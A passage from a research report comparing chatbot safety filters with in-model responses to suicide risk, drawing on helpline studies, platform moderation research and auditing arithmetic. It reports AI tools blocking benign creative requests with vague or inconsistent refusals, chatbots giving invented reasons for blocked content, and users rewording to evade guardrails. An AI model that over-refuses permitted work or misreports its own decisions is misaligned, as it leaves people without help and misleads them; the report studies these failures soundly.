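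The top counsellors made the same useful moves more often than other counsellors, but their replies were less like the service's common replies. They seem to have known what a reply should do and written a new one each time. However, replies were about equally templated in conversations that ended well and badly. Heavy use of stock phrases may therefore be a sign that a counsellor makes less effort, rather than the reason texters feel worse.

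A much larger dataset also suggests that templates do only slight harm. *Crisis counselor language and perceived genuine concern in crisis conversations* (Buda, Tripodi and colleagues, 2024) draws on 404,017 conversations at Crisis Text Line, where all four researchers worked. Of the texters who gave a rating, 86% said they believed the counsellor was genuinely concerned for them. Counsellors there can use a bank of common phrases. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of templated messages lowered the odds of a texter saying this by about 6%, which would take 86% down to about 85%.

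A mismatch in emotional tone had a much stronger association with the ratings. Texters gave higher ratings to counsellors who wrote more positively, but lower ones to counsellors whose tone was far from their own. Each additional standard deviation of mismatch was associated with 34% lower odds, equivalent to a fall from 86% to about 80%. A filter shows the same cheerful notice to everyone who triggers it, whether they are mildly worried or in despair. That uniform tone may be the notice's main weakness, more than the fact that a company wrote it in advance.

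None of these comparisons proves that changing the words would change the outcome. A counsellor probably writes more warmly to a friendly texter, who is also easier to help. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, studied this problem using data from a text-based crisis service and found that simple comparisons often overestimate how much a counsellor's habits affect the result. Chatbot developers could test this directly by randomly varying the wording of a reply, which helplines can't easily do with human counsellors.

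### Referrals and plans

About half of the callers in the 2025 study by Gould and colleagues remembered getting a referral to mental health services. Those callers were no more likely than the others to say that the call had helped a lot or had stopped them from killing themselves, and they were about as likely to have had suicidal thoughts since the call. But among callers who had made a plan for what to do in a future crisis, 73% said the call had done a lot to stop them from killing themselves, compared with 57% of those who had not made one.

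Callers' ratings of the counsellor had the strongest links to their results. Callers who felt that the counsellor had listened, worked on the problem with them and understood the danger reported better results on all three measures. Feeling better after a call may have made them remember the counsellor more kindly, but that can't fully explain why they also had fewer suicidal thoughts later. But these callers may have been easier to help from the start.

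This is weak evidence against referral, because counsellors may give referrals to the people with the hardest problems, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone used one. But it is a good reason not to count a referral as a success as soon as the person receives it. A chatbot test that awards a point for naming a helpline doesn't measure whether the person in distress contacts it.

### The Koko trial

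Only one randomised trial here tests how to get people to take that next step. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, ran it on Koko, an app where people describe a stressful situation and other users help them see it differently. Koko was a for-profit company at the time of the trial, and Morris was one of its founders. It later supplied the safety plan that Claude offers.

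The app randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions in August and September 2017. A classifier checked each post for signs that the writer might be in imminent danger, from themselves or from someone else. If its confidence score was above 95%, it flagged the post automatically. Otherwise three trained moderators reviewed the post, usually within two minutes. The trial's participants were the 1,580 users who wrote a post that led to a crisis flag.

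Everyone in the trial saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. In the control group, that was all, and they carried on using the app. In the other group, the app's bot asked, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" Only about 22% chose "very likely", and the bot let them go straight on so as not to delay them. It showed the rest a menu of possible reasons for not calling, and they could pick more than one:

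| Reason | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| I just want to chat | 53% |
| Don't want police called | 43% |
| Thoughts too intense | 31% |
| Don't trust professionals | 20% |
| Don't have a phone | 14% |

When a user chose a reason, the bot showed two or three sentences that acknowledged the worry and corrected any misconception behind it. The researchers had built the menu by asking thousands of Koko users why they had avoided the services and analysing 245 of the answers. They left out one common answer, that the person wasn't really in danger and could cope alone, because the bot couldn't tell whether this was true, and contradicting someone who was right could have put them off.

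Five hours later, the app asked participants whether they had tried any of the services. Only 41% answered.

| | Usual referral | Referral with the added questions |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 805 | 775 |
| People who answered the follow-up | 327 | 325 |
| Used a crisis service, among those who answered | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| Used a crisis service, if nobody who failed to answer did | 16.1% | 20.5% |

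Among those who answered, the added questions raised the use of crisis services by 9 percentage points, or one extra person for every 11. This estimate is quite uncertain, with a plausible range of about 1.5 to 17 points. If none of the people who didn't answer used crisis services, the gain shrinks to 4.4 points, or one extra person for every 23. That would still be worthwhile, since showing a few sentences of prewritten text takes almost no resources.

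The trial's main weakness is that it relied on people's own reports. A person who has just told a friendly bot why they won't call may feel some pressure to say later that they did. The answers are also odd. About a third of the participants had told the app that they weren't in crisis themselves, because it had misread their post or the post was about someone else. Yet among those who answered the follow-up, 41% of the first group and 48% of the second said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of these people had really been in crisis and denied it. That is plausible, but some may equally have been wrong or untruthful about using the service.

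It is also unclear which part of the addition worked. People who explored more reasons were no more likely to use a service, and no particular reason stood out, though the groups were small. Just asking "how likely are you?" may have made some people think seriously about calling. A company copying the idea should therefore keep the question as well as the explanations.

The trial suggests that a good referral doesn't require a chat model. Koko's classifier was an external filter, and the company had written all of the bot's messages in advance. The script still worked better than a plain list, probably because users answered a question and their answer determined the next message. A company could build the same menu into a crisis banner without involving the chat model.

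A chat model could also respond to reasons the menu doesn't list, such as a fear that a parent will see the phone bill, but it could get the facts wrong. The menu's answers are easy to check in advance, so a sensible combination would have the model find out what is stopping the person, then take the facts about police, cost and privacy from approved text.

More than half of the people who gave a reason said they just wanted to chat. This fits the complaint from mental health professionals that being given only a phone number can feel like being hung up on. A text service would suit these people better than a phone line. In the group with the added questions, 18.5% of participants who answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis text line, and 5.2% said they had used a suicide hotline. Chatbots that give a phone number first may therefore be starting with the option their users are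 less likely to take.

### Repeat callers and time limits

Helplines sometimes limit contact, most often with people who call repeatedly. Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues (2016) found in *Frequent callers to telephone helplines* that frequent callers made up 3% of callers to Lifeline, Australia's largest helpline, but made 60% of the calls. On average, they called nearly 50 times as often as other callers. While a counsellor is talking to a frequent caller, other people may be unable to get through.

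*Systematic Review of Research and Interventions With Frequent Callers* (Mishara, Côté and Dargis) covers 27 studies of how helplines deal with frequent callers. Some proposals limit the number and length of their calls or encourage them to stop calling. Supporters argue that limits free up the lines and help people control a habit. Critics call this abandonment, because frequent callers often have serious physical and mental illnesses and appear to be at least as suicidal as other callers. Many already use other services and feel these don't meet their needs, so telling them to go elsewhere may not help.

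Other proposals keep the contact but give it more structure. A helpline can assign one helper to each frequent caller, write a plan that every helper follows, or ring the person at agreed times so that they don't have to call. All of these have drawbacks. For example, a single helper gives continuity but may make the caller more dependent, and scheduled calls may come at the wrong moment. The review found little evidence on whether any of the ten proposals it collected helps callers. In one Australian programme, trained helpers made 12 calls to each person. Participants were satisfied and some improved, but only 45% stayed to the end and there was no comparison group.

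A controlled study from 1976 gives some support for scheduled contact. According to a summary by Jaycox and colleagues, a crisis centre called one group of people every week for an average of 18 months. They were less depressed than a control group, had better relationships and made better use of professional help. Suicides and suicide risk did not differ between the groups, though suicide is so rare that a small study could easily miss an effect on deaths. More recently, Gould's team interviewed suicidal Lifeline callers who had received follow-up calls, and 80% said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves, but that study too relied on callers' own judgement.

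Interviews with 19 of the Australian frequent callers help explain why one limit won't suit everyone. According to the review by Mishara and colleagues, some described calling as a habit they couldn't resist, some called for support with lasting problems, and others called when a particular event upset them. A limit might help someone in the first group break the habit, but it could leave someone in the third without help on the day they needed it. Heavy chatbot users probably differ in similar ways, and a message count wouldn't show which kind of user a limit would cut off.

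Some helplines also have a norm for the length of an ordinary call. *Users’ Perspectives on Crisis Helplines in Relation to Professional Mental Health Services* mentions a helpline for people in crisis that instructs volunteers to offer every user "10 friendly minutes", so even someone who has come to the wrong place gets a kind conversation before the volunteer says goodbye. Much less has been written about how callers feel about time limits than about how helpers feel about callers who exceed them. Many helpers say that frequent callers leave them frustrated or burnt out. A chatbot doesn't get tired, and one user doesn't block the line for another, so two of the main reasons for these limits don't apply to it. Without them, a limit would have to be justified by its benefit to the user.

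### Sending help without consent

Lifeline counsellors sometimes send police or an ambulance to a caller who hasn't agreed to it. The network's policy makes this a last resort, because it can traumatise or stigmatise people and put them off seeking help again. But counsellors must do it if nothing less intrusive will keep the caller alive.

The network wrote this policy after research suggested that counsellors were sometimes doing too little. In the 2007 monitoring study, researchers heard 33 calls in which a suicide attempt was already in progress. Emergency services went out in six cases, and eight callers changed their minds. In the other 19, the researchers heard nothing that reduced the danger.

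Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, examined what counsellors did under the new policy. In 2012, 132 helpers at eight centres filled in a form after every call in which they judged the caller to be at imminent risk of suicide. Only 15% of the helpers were licensed clinicians and 43% were volunteers, though nearly all had training in suicide intervention or safety planning. They reported on 491 calls, and more than one of these results could apply to the same call:

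| Result | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| The caller agreed to at least one step to stay safe | 76% |
| The danger fell enough that emergency services weren't needed | 39% |
| The helper sent emergency services with the caller's agreement | 19% |
| The helper sent emergency services without the caller's agreement | 25% |

The least intrusive steps were the most common. In 44% of the calls, the caller agreed to do something themselves to reduce the immediate danger, such as following a safety plan, and in 29% they accepted a follow-up call. So even when a helper thinks a caller may be about to die, the two can usually reach an agreement. But one call in four ended with a visit the caller hadn't accepted.

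Little is known about what these callers thought of the visit. The helpers completed the forms, and the later interviews left out anyone who had needed emergency services, so neither study includes callers' own views on whether an unwanted visit saved them or made things worse. There is better evidence that people fear it beforehand. Besides the 43% of reluctant Koko users who didn't want the police called, Jaroszewski and colleagues cite research in which 40% of suicidal helpline callers named fear of hospitalisation as a barrier to getting help.

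Koko's bot told worried users that such interventions were extremely rare and happened in less than 1% of cases. That figure can be accurate across all calls but misleading for the person reading it. Suppose that 2% of callers are at imminent risk and helpers send emergency services without consent to a quarter of them. The rate for all callers is then 0.5%, but for someone at imminent risk, with a plan and the means to carry it out, it is about 25%. A chatbot that gives everyone the overall figure would mislead the people at highest risk, who have the most reason to ask.

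A more honest answer would be: "Counsellors try to agree on a plan with you, and most calls don't involve the police. If they believe you're about to die and can't find another way to keep you safe, they may send someone without your permission." Some people will decide not to call after reading this. But if a false reassurance persuades someone to call and the police then arrive, that person may never trust a helpline or a chatbot again.

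### What carries over to chatbots

Helpline call limits are weaker support for ending chats automatically than they might seem, because a counsellor can first ask whether the caller still intends to die, agree on what will happen next and arrange to ring back. Proposals to limit frequent callers often include a fresh check for suicide risk, so that someone in real danger still gets help, but a filter that locks the chat and displays a helpline number makes no such check.

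A counsellor who offends a caller by asking about suicide too bluntly can also hear the change in the caller's voice and apologise. A chatbot can detect the offence only if the user complains in writing, though even a fixed notice could offer a menu option such as "this isn't what I meant".

The evidence about callers applies least well to chatbot users, because callers chose to contact a crisis service. Someone who calls 988 expects questions about suicide, but someone complaining to a chatbot about work may find them intrusive. Callers' high satisfaction is a good reason to tell chatbot users that a call will probably go better than they fear, but it doesn't show that 98% of them would be glad to have called.

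Koko's users were more like chatbot users, since they had come to an app for support and a classifier had flagged them. But most were probably young (the average age in a separate survey was 18), and the app was made for emotional problems. Results could well be worse in a general-purpose chatbot, where some people will type the worrying sentence while asking for help with an email.

A referral also works only if somebody answers the call. *Consumer Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology and Automation* reports that one in five calls to Australia's Lifeline went unanswered in 2021, when demand was unusually high. If chatbots became better at persuading people to call, waiting times could get longer unless helplines hired more staff. The model or the notice should therefore give a second option, such as a text line.

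A chatbot company could settle much of the remaining uncertainty by repeating the Koko trial with three groups. One would get the usual helpline number, another Koko's fixed menu, and the third a conversation with the chat model about what is stopping them from calling. About 1,100 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in helpline use from 20% to 25%. The company could give each group a different code word to text to the helpline, so that the helpline could count contacts from each group without relying on people's own reports or learning which chatbot accounts they came from. A week later, the company should also ask people whether they are safe and whether the contact helped, since getting more people to call is only useful if the calls help them.

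## What research on platform moderation shows

Social networks removed posts automatically long before chatbots blocked replies, and researchers have tracked what millions of people did after their posts were removed. A removed post resembles a blocked reply because a program, or a stranger applying a rule, interrupts what someone is trying to say and often gives no reason. Reddit alone removed over 204 million posts in the first half of 2025 (Alsup, 2026, *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*).

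Platform moderation differs from chatbot filtering mainly in that a post has an audience. Removing a post can protect other readers, and its author can still talk to a friend in private. Blocking a chatbot's reply interrupts an exchange that was already private, and in a conversation about suicide it is likely to protect only the user. The loss can feel similar, though. One Reddit user quoted in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) was sad that "no one will reply with any help or advice".

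### Whether explanations help

Each Reddit community has its own rules and volunteer moderators, who can explain why they removed a post, have a bot explain, or say nothing. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, used a sample of 32 million posts to see how these choices related to what users did afterwards. Users who got an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed, and explanations from people had no significant advantage over explanations from bots.

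This favours a filter that explains its decision over one that doesn't. It doesn't show that the chat model should deliver the explanation, since a bot's message worked about as well as a person's. But the measure of success suits Reddit much better than a crisis. Fewer removals on Reddit usually mean that someone has learned the rules, while fewer blocks in conversations about suicide may only mean that people have learned to hide suicidal thoughts.

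Attitudes follow the same pattern as behaviour. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after one of their posts was removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37% did not understand why it had happened, and 29% expressed frustration. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to consider posting again. Communities that explain removals may also treat people better in other ways, so the explanation might not account for the whole difference.

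An explanation also has to contain something the user can act on. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, an online discussion of the Reddit research among people who run forums, one participant suggested giving authors a reason that would help them fix the post, even if a moderator picked it from a prewritten list. Another complained that the label "inappropriate" was too vague. The chatbot notice "This content is unavailable" is also too vague. A filter could instead display, "An automatic check stopped this reply because the conversation seemed to be about suicide. If that's wrong, you can say so and carry on."

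Some of the benefit of moderation on Reddit comes from seeing other people's posts removed, which can't happen in a private chat. Alsup describes a study by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu of about 10,000 users in 40 communities. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and wrote posts that other people rated more highly, especially if they had received an explanation. They also seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) found that people in two large communities posted more after seeing explanations addressed to others. Chatbot users never see one another's notices, so many will see their first one in the middle of a crisis, which is a good reason to explain the limits in advance.

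### Bots, moderators and the wording of a notice

The largest study of these messages, *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), found that people responded best to bots. It examined 11.8 million removals affecting 9.3 million Reddit users between 2021 and 2025, and sorted the messages by whether they came from a bot, an individual moderator or an account shared by a moderation team. It then estimated how likely each user was to have withdrawn (posted far less than before) or resisted (continued to have an unusually large share of posts removed by moderators). Users who did neither counted as compliant.

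Users were least likely to withdraw after a message from a bot. The average probability of withdrawal was about 7 percentage points higher after a message from an individual moderator and 8.5 points higher after one from a shared account. Compliance was also highest after a bot's message. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people see a bot's message as applying a rule impersonally rather than judging them. A shared account may have the worst effect because it seems neither human nor automatic, and users feel they cannot appeal to it.

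This is the strongest evidence from platforms in favour of a filter notice that is plainly automatic. The bots' advantage was larger for harmful or illegal content than for formatting mistakes. However, bots may handle the most clear-cut cases within each category, and users might accept those removals whether a bot or a person announced them. The researchers identified bots by looking for "bot" or "auto" in the username, which will have misclassified some accounts.

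Most importantly, the study compared the bot with a moderator the user probably didn't know. A chat model that has been talking with the user for an hour is in a very different position, so the study can't show that an automatic notice would work better than a refusal in the model's usual voice. Its results do suggest that a company should avoid the ambiguity of the shared account. A notice signed "The Safety Team" could be ambiguous in the same way if no one on that team wrote it or will follow it up.

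Zhou and colleagues also compared the wording of the messages. Messages that gave reasons met less resistance, while long and elaborate ones met more. The link between length and resistance was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems. Chatbot Arena users preferred longer refusals, but a long message about a serious violation may feel like a lecture. For someone in distress, one short reason is probably the safest choice.

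Messages that addressed the user directly and warmly led to less withdrawal but more resistance. Moderators on Reddit have to weigh one against the other. In a crisis, keeping the person in contact matters far more than whether they obey the rule, so this result slightly favours a warm reply from the model. The details of wording are uncertain, however. Of 480 tests of whether the effect of a message's style depended on the context, only 33 remained significant after the researchers corrected for running so many. They also caution that their findings may not apply to platforms for more vulnerable people.

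### How people interpret silence

People who get no explanation tend to come up with their own. In *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, West (2018) surveyed 519 social media users who had experienced moderation and studied their "folk theories", or informal beliefs about how the system works. These beliefs shaped how users felt about the platform. West argues that moderation should educate people instead of punishing them. The Reddit survey found that users who received no notice of a removal formed theories about it, which reinforced their negative attitudes.

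The most suspicious theories concern shadowbanning, in which a platform limits who can see a user's posts without telling the user. Tech Policy Press' *Shadowbanning* reports that nearly one in ten American social media users believe it has happened to them, and that this belief led to isolation and deep distrust. University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* describes research that also found frustration and negative views of the platforms among people who thought their posts had been suppressed. Many of them may have been wrong, since a post can fail because few people like it. But users can't easily rule out shadowbanning when a platform is known to limit some posts secretly.

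A chatbot's closest equivalent to silent moderation is a vague answer that hides a refusal. Zheng and colleagues' participants preferred these answers to any open refusal, but nobody told them that anything was missing. A user who discovers the practice later may begin to suspect every vague answer. The research on silent moderation therefore supports openness, but it doesn't favour filters or models, since either can disclose that it is withholding something. Filters have a practical advantage because the wording of their notices is fixed, while a developer has to train a model to be open and then check that it is.

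### Whether appeals help

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes a large online experiment that tested several ways of appealing against automated moderation. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made people see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

The written appeals help explain this. People disputed the decision, but also the aims of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the system. An appeal can reverse one decision but can do little about the other complaints. The result concerns how people felt, so it doesn't show that appeals fail to correct mistakes.

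Appeals are most useful when the user knows something the platform doesn't. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) begins with the case of Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended at a time when it required people to use their real names. He had a good idea of what had gone wrong, so he needed a way to correct it.

Chatbot users are often in this position. The woman who asked for help with a goodbye message could clear up a false alarm by writing, "It's for my colleagues, I'm changing jobs." She needs to be able to do this at once, because a review that finishes after her last day at work would be no use to her. This favours in-model responses, since the model can use her correction in its next reply. A filter would need a button for reporting mistakes and some way to reassess the conversation. But the model shouldn't simply accept whatever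 the user claims. Even if the message really is for her colleagues, the model should still ask about her remark that her family would manage better without her.

### Moderation on AI services

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, studied how these problems appear on AI services. They first read the late-2024 policies of 14 tools that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only five clearly described a way to appeal without legal action, and most of those appeals were for restricted accounts, not for blocked requests or removed replies. One image service advised unhappy users to try a different prompt.

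The researchers then collected 1,123 Reddit posts about moderation during creative work, such as writing stories or making pictures. They analysed a random sample of 130 posts and the 3,839 comments beneath them, which covered six tools. Users reported that all six blocked plainly malicious requests, for example for pornography or scams, and some were glad of it. They also described these failures:

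| Failure that users described | Tools affected, out of six |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the context of the task | 6 |
| False alarms | 5 |
| Treating similar requests differently | 5 |
| Unclear explanations | 5 |
| Vague rules | 3 |
| Ineffective appeals | 3 |

The counts show how widespread each complaint was, not how often the failure happened. People rarely post about a filter that worked properly, and some tools had far more posts than others. But the complaints closely match those from social networks. One user became so afraid of triggering a warning that they stopped trying ideas and eventually stopped using the tool. Another waited five months to get an account back. In a summary published by the University of Chicago, Gao said such problems could shift what people express away from what they originally intended.

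AI services have a problem that a Reddit bot doesn't, because users can ask the model why something disappeared and it may invent an answer. Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reported getting nonsensical reasons. One person making pencil sketches of foxes lost one image out of four and asked ChatGPT why. It replied that it didn't know, which was probably the most accurate answer it could give. Gao and colleagues recommend that services tell users at which stage moderation stopped the request and which rule it may have broken. This supports using filters that come with an explanation, and the explanations would work best if the service gave the model the same information.

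Another of their recommendations leans towards the model. Where a false alarm is likely, they suggest that the service cover the content, show a warning or generate a modified reply instead of blocking everything. A modified reply to the woman's request could combine a short farewell to colleagues with a question about how she is. Covering self-harm instructions would be a poor choice if the user could uncover them with a tap. The study didn't test whether any of these measures leaves users better off.

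Gao and colleagues left out Character.AI because a role-playing service might have different priorities, and they looked only at creative tasks. However, Lee and colleagues interviewed people in relationships with chatbots, who described similar reactions, including changing how they wrote to avoid the guardrails. These people have more at stake than someone who loses a picture of a fox and can make another, because a person who learns to avoid a painful subject with a companion may not raise it anywhere else.

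### Whether blocking moves people elsewhere

Blocking a tag can stop people from using it without stopping the activity associated with it. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) describes a study led by Stevie Chancellor of communities that treat eating disorders as an acceptable choice. In 2012 Instagram stopped showing search results for some of these communities' most common tags. The researchers examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that people largely stopped using those tags but switched to new ones. Posts with the new tags drew 15 to 30% more likes and comments, and discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than the wider community did.

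The ban may not have made anyone more ill. The members who moved to the new tags may already have been the most committed, in which case the ban separated them from milder members without changing what they wrote. Either way, the activity continued. Chancellor suggested letting people search for the tags but showing links to help organisations on the results page, much like a crisis banner beside a chatbot's reply. The study therefore supports using a notice rather than a block, but it provides no evidence about how well a model would respond.

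A stricter measure on Reddit seems to have worked better. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) contrasts Chancellor's result with research on Reddit's 2015 ban of several hateful communities. Members who stayed active on Reddit cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. That figure excludes those who quit Reddit, some of whom may have continued on other sites. Closing a community also breaks up the group, while hiding its tags leaves members free to find one another again.

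Weak moderation also has dangers. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compares discussions of eating disorders on Twitter, Reddit and TikTok. People expressed similar worries and looked for support on all three, but Twitter's weaker moderation coincided with closed groups that amplified support for anorexia. The platforms differ in many other ways, including how easily users can form such groups, so moderation may explain only part of the contrast.

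A chatbot user has no group to rebuild, but can open a different chatbot within a minute. The woman who took her questions about prayer from ChatGPT to Gemini switched after a refusal that didn't involve anything dangerous. A company that blocks a whole subject may therefore send people in distress to a service with weaker safeguards. People have less reason to leave if the model refuses only something narrow, such as information about methods, and stays helpful about everything else. This is a modest argument for in-model responses, though none of these studies followed people from one chatbot to another.

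### Posts about self-harm and recovery

People who write about their own self-harm or eating disorder resemble chatbot users in distress more closely than the average Reddit user does. Many post for support, and the words they need are often the ones that trigger a filter. *For an App Supposed to Make Its Users Feel Better* (2022), an analysis of reviews of mental health apps, describes a user whose post about a condition related to eating disorders was removed because moderators misunderstood it. Another reviewer complained that posts by people saying they wanted to kill themselves stayed up. Both are errors in judging what a person means, and together they can make an app feel unsafe and arbitrary to the people it is meant for.

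Covering a post is gentler than removing it, but it can still hurt. People interviewed for *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* said that blurred images and warnings let them choose whether to look, if the warning specifically named self-harm. They thought graphic images of fresh injuries should be covered, but worried that covering healed scars would add to the stigma. Some knew of accounts that had repeatedly lost posts about recovery or raising awareness, but this evidence is second-hand because none of the interviewees had had a post removed.

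Feuston, Taylor and Piper (2020) argue more broadly in *Conformity of Eating Disorders* that moderation pushes people towards an accepted version of mental illness and treats other bodies and experiences as abnormal. A chatbot filter could easily do the same. If it allowed "I'm finding things hard" but blocked a frank description of an urge to self-harm, users would learn which kinds of suffering they may mention.

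These findings favour in-model responses more clearly than other platform research does. Someone who writes "I looked at my scars today" may be proud of a year without self-harm or close to starting again, and a model can ask which it is. A filter that reads the whole conversation might also interpret the message correctly, but it can't ask the person to confirm. However, the studies didn't compare filters with in-model responses, and a model would be no improvement if it answered every mention of scars with the same worried paragraph.

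Human moderators in mental health communities do much more than remove posts. *The Effect of Moderation on Online Mental Health Conversations* (2020) cites research on forums for adolescents in which moderators kept the atmosphere positive, set boundaries, reported posts about crises and encouraged people to practise self-care. A chat model could do most of this within the conversation, but reporting a crisis needs a separate system and someone to receive the report.

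### Helpline notices

Search engines have used crisis banners for much longer than chatbots. According to *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients*, Google began showing a suicide prevention phone number above certain search results in 2010. The search engine still shows all the results, so these banners are a good test of what a banner achieves by itself.

Research on platform moderation may show fairly little. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, analysed ten months of anonymous Google and Bing searches about suicide from Britain, Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States. People who saw a helpline notice were neither more nor less likely to search for suicide-related information again, beyond what chance could explain. But searching again is a poor measure of harm. Someone could call the helpline, feel better and still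 search the following week, and the search records would not show the call.

*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* measured clicks and hotline calls, which are closer to the purpose of a notice. The researchers placed advertisements among the results for suicide-related searches, linking to a page with the national hotline's number. Many people clicked even though Google's own banner was probably already on the screen, and in the first study a high number called from the page. The paper concludes that the banner is not enough. Some of these callers might have used the banner's number if there had been no advertisement, but the clicks at least show that people were still looking for help after the banner appeared.

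Part of the reason may be that official help seems cold. *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients* cites research in which suicidal people found formal online help too impersonal, too focused on information and lacking in new advice. It sometimes left them feeling hopeless. They were attracted to informal sources that answered immediately and let them stay anonymous, and a chatbot offers something similar. Replacing the chatbot's reply with a helpline notice therefore gives them the kind of help they had found inadequate instead of the kind they preferred.

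This evidence favours keeping the banner alongside the conversation. The banner takes up little space and will reach some people whom the model fails to help. With the number still on the screen, a chatbot can ask questions like those in the Koko trial about what stops people from calling, which a search page has no natural place for.

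## What can be checked afterwards

After a complaint or a death, someone has to work out what the chatbot service did and whether it should have acted differently. Filters and models leave different records. Filters' reputation for being easier to audit is fair for the messages they flag, but much less so for the ones they miss.

### Events and transcripts

Each time a filter acts, the service can save an entry with the time, score, threshold, classifier version and action. For the earlier message about a commute, the entry might be "08:14, score 0.55, threshold 0.50, version 12, banner shown". A model that declines in its own voice leaves only a transcript, which someone must read to decide whether the model declined and how well.

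| Task | Filter events | Model transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | A computer can count every action | A person or another model must first label each reply |
| Replaying old cases on a new version | Easy if the service kept the messages | Works for one reply at a time |
| Explaining one decision | Gives the rule, but not the reason for the score | Gives the whole reply, but not the reason for it |
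| Detecting gradual change | Small changes are visible within a week | Needs many graded transcripts |

A company can test a new classifier by running it on last month's messages and listing those that would now get a different action. If it saved the scores but not the messages, it can still test a different threshold. But if it saved scores only for flagged messages, it can test only a higher threshold, because it has no record of what a lower one would have caught.

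Models are harder to replay than filters. A model may write a different reply each time, so one run isn't enough. The user's later messages also respond to what the old model wrote. Suppose the old model gave the man with the sleeping tablets a helpline number, and he wrote, "I tried them already." If the new model instead asks whether he is alone, his message no longer makes sense. The developer can test a single reply, as Anthropic did when it had newer models continue old conversations, or have another model play the man for the rest of the conversation. Either way, the developer needs the system prompt and any notes the model received that day, which a user's screenshot doesn't include.

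Neither record fully explains a decision. A score of 0.55 against a threshold of 0.50 explains why the banner appeared, but not why the message scored 0.55. To find out which phrases raised the score, a developer can delete some and score the message again. The same method works on a model, but the developer has to generate many replies to each version of the conversation to separate the effect of the change from chance. Asking the model for its reasons is much quicker but much less reliable, as Brooks found when ChatGPT's reply described a moderation flag that didn't exist.

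Gradual change is clearly easier to detect with a filter than with a model. The filter in the earlier example flags 11,335 of a million users in a week, and chance would normally move that number by about 100, so a change of 3% would stand out. The cause might be the users rather than the filter, but the company can check by scoring the same set of test messages every week. With a model, the company would need to grade about 1,200 transcripts from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in bad replies from 6% to 9%.

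### What a filter's log leaves out

The filter in that example misses 150 of the 1,500 users at risk. They make up about one in 6,600 of the roughly 989,000 unflagged users, and the log has no events for them because the filter did nothing. A reviewer reading unflagged users' conversations at random would have to check about 20,000 users for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. Finding 30 would require checking about 200,000 users and would still give only a rough estimate of the total.

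False alarms are far easier to measure than misses. About 12% of the flags in the example are correct, and a reviewer who read 300 of the flagged cases would probably get an estimate between 8% and 16%. An auditor who works only from the log will therefore find plenty of evidence of false alarms but almost none of misses. The auditor would naturally recommend raising the threshold, which would increase the number of misses.

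A company can search for missed users more efficiently if it saves every score. Suppose 100 of the 150 missed users are in the top 1% of unflagged scores. A reviewer who reads only those cases will find about one missed user in every 99 cases. But this search won't find people whose messages scored very low. The company can also plant test messages, though these cover only the kinds of danger its testers thought of. The Sona study used a questionnaire as a second source of alerts, which could pick up people whose conversations gave no sign of danger.

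The same problem affects audits of the model, because someone has to find the conversations with people at risk before grading the replies. If 0.15% of users are at risk, finding 300 of them at random means checking 200,000 users, so a company will naturally use a classifier instead. Any conversation the classifier misses never reaches the grader, and models are known to do worse when the danger is less obvious. The model's measured failure rate could look low partly because the hardest cases are missing.

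Filter decisions are easier to count and replay than in-character responses, but finding a filter's worst failures still requires transcripts. If a service keeps only filter events, perhaps for good privacy reasons, the conversations its filter missed are almost impossible to study.

### How many good transcripts are enough

If a grader reads 300 randomly chosen transcripts of conversations with people at risk and finds no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no failures only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). In general, *n* transcripts without a failure put the rate below roughly 3/*n*, with the same confidence.

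| Failure rate to rule out | Transcripts needed, with no failures | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

A single failure would raise the last requirement from 30,000 to about 47,000 transcripts. If 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and each has one such conversation, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 180 failures a week.

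These numbers are valid only if the transcripts are independent and come from real use. Thirty thousand variations on ten invented scenarios would provide much less evidence. The result also applies only to the model version and system prompt that produced the transcripts.

The arithmetic is the same for a filter, but repeating the test takes less work. Once people have labelled 30,000 messages as dangerous or harmless, the company can test every later version of its filter against the same labels within minutes. A new model writes new replies, and each one has to be graded. This is probably the best argument that filters are easier to audit. It applies to misses as well as false alarms, as long as the labelled messages include the kinds that real filters miss.

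### Whether AI graders are reliable

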